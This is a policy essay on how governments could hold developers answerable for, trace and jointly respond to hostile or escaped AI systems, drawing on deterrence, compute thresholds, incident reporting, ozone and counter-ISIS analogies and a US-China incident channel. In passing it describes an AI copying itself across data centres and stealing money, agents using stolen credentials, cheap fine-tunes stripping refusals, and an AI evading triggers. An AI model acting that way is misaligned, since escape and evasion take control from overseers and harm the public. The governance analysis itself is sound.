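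Deterrence relies heavily on the unitary-actor assumption. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney acknowledges that he treats the United States and China as unified actors, even though private companies make many of the important American decisions. He expects Washington to take more control if China begins sabotage, so the assumption could become more accurate once the conflict starts. He puts the chance that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it at 70 per cent. He gives a 60 per cent chance that China would then respond with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent for the whole sequence. This result is sensitive to small changes in the estimates. Lowering each by ten points gives 15 per cent, and raising each by ten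 points gives 39 per cent.

The bigger difficulty begins if the AI escapes. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a system that copies itself into scattered data centres and steals money to fund larger projects. The country that built it might want it stopped as much as anyone, so threatening that country would achieve nothing, and bombing the data centres would hit uninvolved countries. Destroying most of the copies might not be enough either. An army that loses 99.99 per cent of its soldiers is finished, but destroying the same share of a million copies would leave 100, any of which could multiply again on enough chips.

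Hendrycks and colleagues offer a partial answer in their plans for chips, which they compare to uranium. If governments know where the advanced chips are, they know where large numbers of copies could run. But a record of chip locations would not expose an escaped system hiding among the paying customers of an ordinary data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that AI-assisted attacks may be hard to trace and could cause great powers to escalate against each other. A doctrine that treats every dangerous AI as some state's project makes such mistaken escalation more likely.

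### Holding the developer responsible

The frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois place duties on developers. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

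Holding developers answerable is practical because they have the records, as they did in the incidents of 2026. As long as a developer keeps the model's weights on its own servers, it can also stop the model.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, the party that trained the model and the party that controls its instances can be different. Someone might download the model, train it to stop refusing requests and run 10,000 instances. That person controls all of the instances but did not train the original model. Regulators then have to decide at what point the modified model counts as that person's own.

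The European Commission proposed a test in July 2025, in its guidelines on the duties that the EU's AI Act places on providers of general-purpose models. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. When the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of a fixed threshold:

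- For a model that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations, so the limit is about 3.3 × 10²⁴.
- For any other general-purpose model, the threshold is 10²³ operations, so the limit is about 3.3 × 10²².

A third of the original computing power is a high threshold. By the rule that training takes about 6*ND* operations, fine-tuning all of a model's weights takes as much computing power per token as the original training. If the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, the modifier would have to fine-tune it on more than 5 trillion to become a provider. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens, which could easily be enough to change what a model refuses, would take less than a thousandth of 1 per cent of the original computing power.

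The test sensibly spares small firms that adapt a model to their business, and large amounts of further training probably do change a model's abilities more than small amounts. But the danger of a fine-tune depends on what it changes, and a small one can remove a safeguard that was expensive to build. The test also applies to each modifier separately. If 50 companies each use 1 per cent of the original computing power on their own variants, they use half of it in total, but none becomes a provider. The original developer still has duties for the original model, but it cannot recall the variants.

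### Making systems traceable

Governments could put off choosing a unit if they had records they could sort in several ways. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues (2024) propose giving each instance, such as a single chat session, an identifier linked to information that other parties can look up before dealing with that instance. They compare this to aviation, where an identifier refers to a particular Boeing 747 and also leads to information about others of the same type.

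Aviation also shows how such records can help. A Boeing 737 MAX flown by an Indonesian airline crashed in October 2018, and another flown by an Ethiopian airline crashed in March 2019. Investigators could see at once that both aircraft were of the same new type. Within days of the second crash, regulators around the world had grounded all 737 MAX aircraft, without having to suspect any coordination between them.

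*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests linking each action to the agent and to its user, developer and deployer. A government that blames the model and one that blames the company could then examine the same evidence and group it differently. But the identifiers in such a record must be usable outside the organisation that issued them. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which tell instances apart within one domain, from global ones, which let anyone on the internet refer to a particular system. Hugging Face would have needed a global identifier to recognise OpenAI's agents in July.

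Those agents might not have shown an identifier. They used stolen credentials, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) acknowledges that attackers could also steal identifiers or use them to target particular agents and their users. It adds that extending the system to all software may be infeasible because ordinary programs have no such identifiers. A website could refuse any agent without an identifier, but a hostile agent could then pretend to be an ordinary program. Identifiers are therefore most useful for agents whose operators are cooperative but careless, which describes the 2026 cases fairly well. They would be much less useful against someone who ran altered open weights and wanted to stay hidden.

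Little of this exists yet. *AICID* (2026) describes an early prototype that gives AI contributors to scientific research a permanent identifier and records their base model, version and human operator. This is the information needed to link instances to a model family, but a registry of research contributors is very different from a registry of agents that can act on other people's computers. Many organisations already give local identifiers to programs that log in to their systems, but the broader schemes for agents are still proposals.

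Incident reporting is further along. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, New York will impose a similar duty from January, and the EU requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. These reports are most useful when someone combines them. Suppose ten companies use one model, each normally has one unexplained incident a month, and a flaw then doubles the rate. A company that sees two incidents has little reason to worry, because chance alone produces two or more in about 26 per cent of months. But without a flaw, the ten companies together would have 20 or more in only about 0.3 per cent of months, so an office with all the reports could detect a flaw that no single company would notice.

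It could do so only if the reports named the underlying model and used the same definition of an incident. California plans to publish anonymised totals from 2027, which will protect companies but may prevent outsiders from seeing when ten reports concern one model family. The state's definition of an incident is also narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, but the Hugging Face attack injured nobody. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and lawyers could dispute whether the attack met that test.

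### Agreeing on triggers

Governments can also agree in advance on triggers for action. A trigger might be an event, such as an AI agent breaking into a power company in another country, or a capability, such as a model copying itself to new servers without help during a test. When either occurs, every member of the agreement takes steps it has already promised, such as preserving records or suspending similar models, while the search for the cause continues. Governments that would blame different adversaries only have to agree that the event took place.

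*Superintelligence Strategy* is sceptical of agreements to halt development when a test finds a dangerous capability. It argues that armed forces want those capabilities, and that without verification each side will suspect the other of working in secret. This is a serious objection to triggers that require a state to give up an advantage, but a weaker one to a duty to warn others or to cut off an agent that is attacking someone, because few states gain from leaving such an agent running.

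A trigger also gives people a reason to stay just below it. Delaney notes that the United States could expand its computing capacity so gradually that China never had a clear moment to intervene, although he adds that a vague limit can still deter. A series of small AI attacks could likewise leave governments without a clear moment to respond. If an agreement applies only to attacks that affect at least 1,000 people, 40 attacks affecting 900 each will never trigger it. A second trigger, set at a total of 10,000 people a year, would apply at the twelfth attack. Governments could count every attack by an AI agent towards that total, whoever sent it, so they would not have to prove first that the attacks were connected.

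### Ozone and the Islamic State

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the best example of states acting together against a threat that no single actor caused. In 1985, British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and researchers soon confirmed that the cause was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. The protocol set limits on specific substances, so negotiators could sign it even if they disagreed about whether manufacturers, consumers or rich countries were most to blame. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

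Two of the Montreal Protocol's rules addressed problems that could also defeat a coalition against AI. Members restricted trade in the listed ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed out, which made refusing to join expensive. From 1990, a fund helped poorer countries pay for the switch away from those chemicals. A coalition against AI could likewise limit chip sales to countries that refused to join, and compensate those that gave up a useful model.

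AI instances would be harder to monitor than ozone-depleting gases. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no new production. Measurements in South Korea and Japan later traced roughly half of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The scientists did not have to rely on countries' reports because the gas reached their instruments. An AI instance leaves no comparable trace in the air, and observers cannot tell from a data centre's electricity use which models it is running.

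Unlike CFCs, a capable AI system that knew about a trigger might change its behaviour to avoid the limits. Manufacturers had also developed substitutes for CFCs that did much the same job. The ozone case is therefore encouraging about restraining developers before a dangerous system exists, but much less so about containing a system that is already resisting.

The coalition against the Islamic State (ISIS) began in September 2014 and grew to more than 80 members. Some bombed ISIS positions or trained Iraqi troops, while others worked to cut off its money, stop its foreign recruits or counter its propaganda. The UN Security Council separately required all states to freeze the assets of people and groups it listed as associated with ISIS and al-Qaeda. Governments could add members of the network to the list one at a time without settling how tightly its leaders controlled them.

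By March 2019, the coalition's local partners had taken the last of the territory that ISIS held in Syria and Iraq, but its affiliates elsewhere survived. In March 2024, gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow, and the United States attributed the attack to the Afghan branch. The coalition did best against the part of ISIS that most resembled a state, and a coalition against hostile AI models would probably also do best against those running in large, known data centres. A list of hostile models would be harder to maintain than a list of people, since anyone with the weights can rename a model in seconds or alter it slightly so it no longer matches the listed file.

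### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have begun to set up something close to an event trigger. They held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, names Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the leaders of the two sides. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents.

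The US and Chinese governments used different names for the subject. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese government referred to AI in both cases. China's foreign ministry, quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, said that it "respects the US side's wording". The difference evidently did not prevent an agreement, which is weak evidence that governments can cooperate without describing the threat in the same way.

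Vagueness about what counts as an incident could do more harm. InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an autonomous agent getting unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a more serious trigger, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack would meet Triolo's standard but perhaps not Chan's.

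Triolo adds that both countries would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divides possible incidents into accidents during research and deliberate attacks using AI. If the channel treated these differently, officials would again face the problem of attribution, because they would have to establish who was behind an attack before they knew how to report it.

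On 10 November, Bessent was still describing the channel as something the two countries were setting up. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, also quotes him as expecting an exchange of good practice on testing models before release. Xi and Donald Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, but it does not mention the channel. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the meeting produced no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of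 military SI* reported that no written statement included this. The two sides scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November.

Rivalry between the United States and China limits how much either government will share. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that on 20 November Trump said the two countries could work together on safeguards, and also that "Whoever wins SI wins". A channel can also close when relations worsen. According to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, the two countries' talks on military safety at sea stopped in August 2022, after the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and did not resume until April 2024. If an AI emergency happened during a similar 20-month gap, the governments would have to communicate some other way.

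### Regulation and alliance

Most of the developer laws are not balancing in the realist sense, because one government imposes them on companies under its authority, and a reporting deadline or a fine brings a state neither arms nor allies. Measures between states may count as balancing. Limiting a rival's chips restricts the growth of its power, and strengthening one's own networks is a form of arming even if no one knows who will attack them. MAIM depends on threats of force, which its proponents consider necessary because they expect states to break treaties without them.

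Comparing what an alliance does with what these measures do is more informative than arguing about the label.

| What an alliance does | Possible substitute | What the substitute lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Warns its members | Incident reports and a government channel | Warnings of attacks that the operator missed or concealed |
| Limits the opponent's growth | Chip controls and duties on developers | Reach into a country that refuses to take part |
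| Shares the costs | A common fund, as for ozone | Any promise to help a member under attack |
| Deters the opponent | Penalties or sabotage aimed at its owner | Any hold over a system without an owner |
| Fights the opponent | Separate national defences | A joint command and pooled forces |

The promise to help a member under attack may be the hardest of these to replace. Regulation sets out what a country must do about its own companies, but a small state whose hospitals and banks had stopped working would want others to send engineers, lend it computing power and perhaps disable servers abroad.

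Existing alliances show that states can make such a promise without naming an enemy. Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty commits NATO's members to assist any member that suffers an armed attack, whoever the attacker is. NATO has invoked it once, on 12 September 2001, the day after al-Qaeda, a loose network, attacked New York and Washington. The decision was conditional on showing that the attack had come from abroad, so the allies still waited to learn who was responsible. They confirmed that the condition had been met on 2 October, after American officials briefed them on the evidence.
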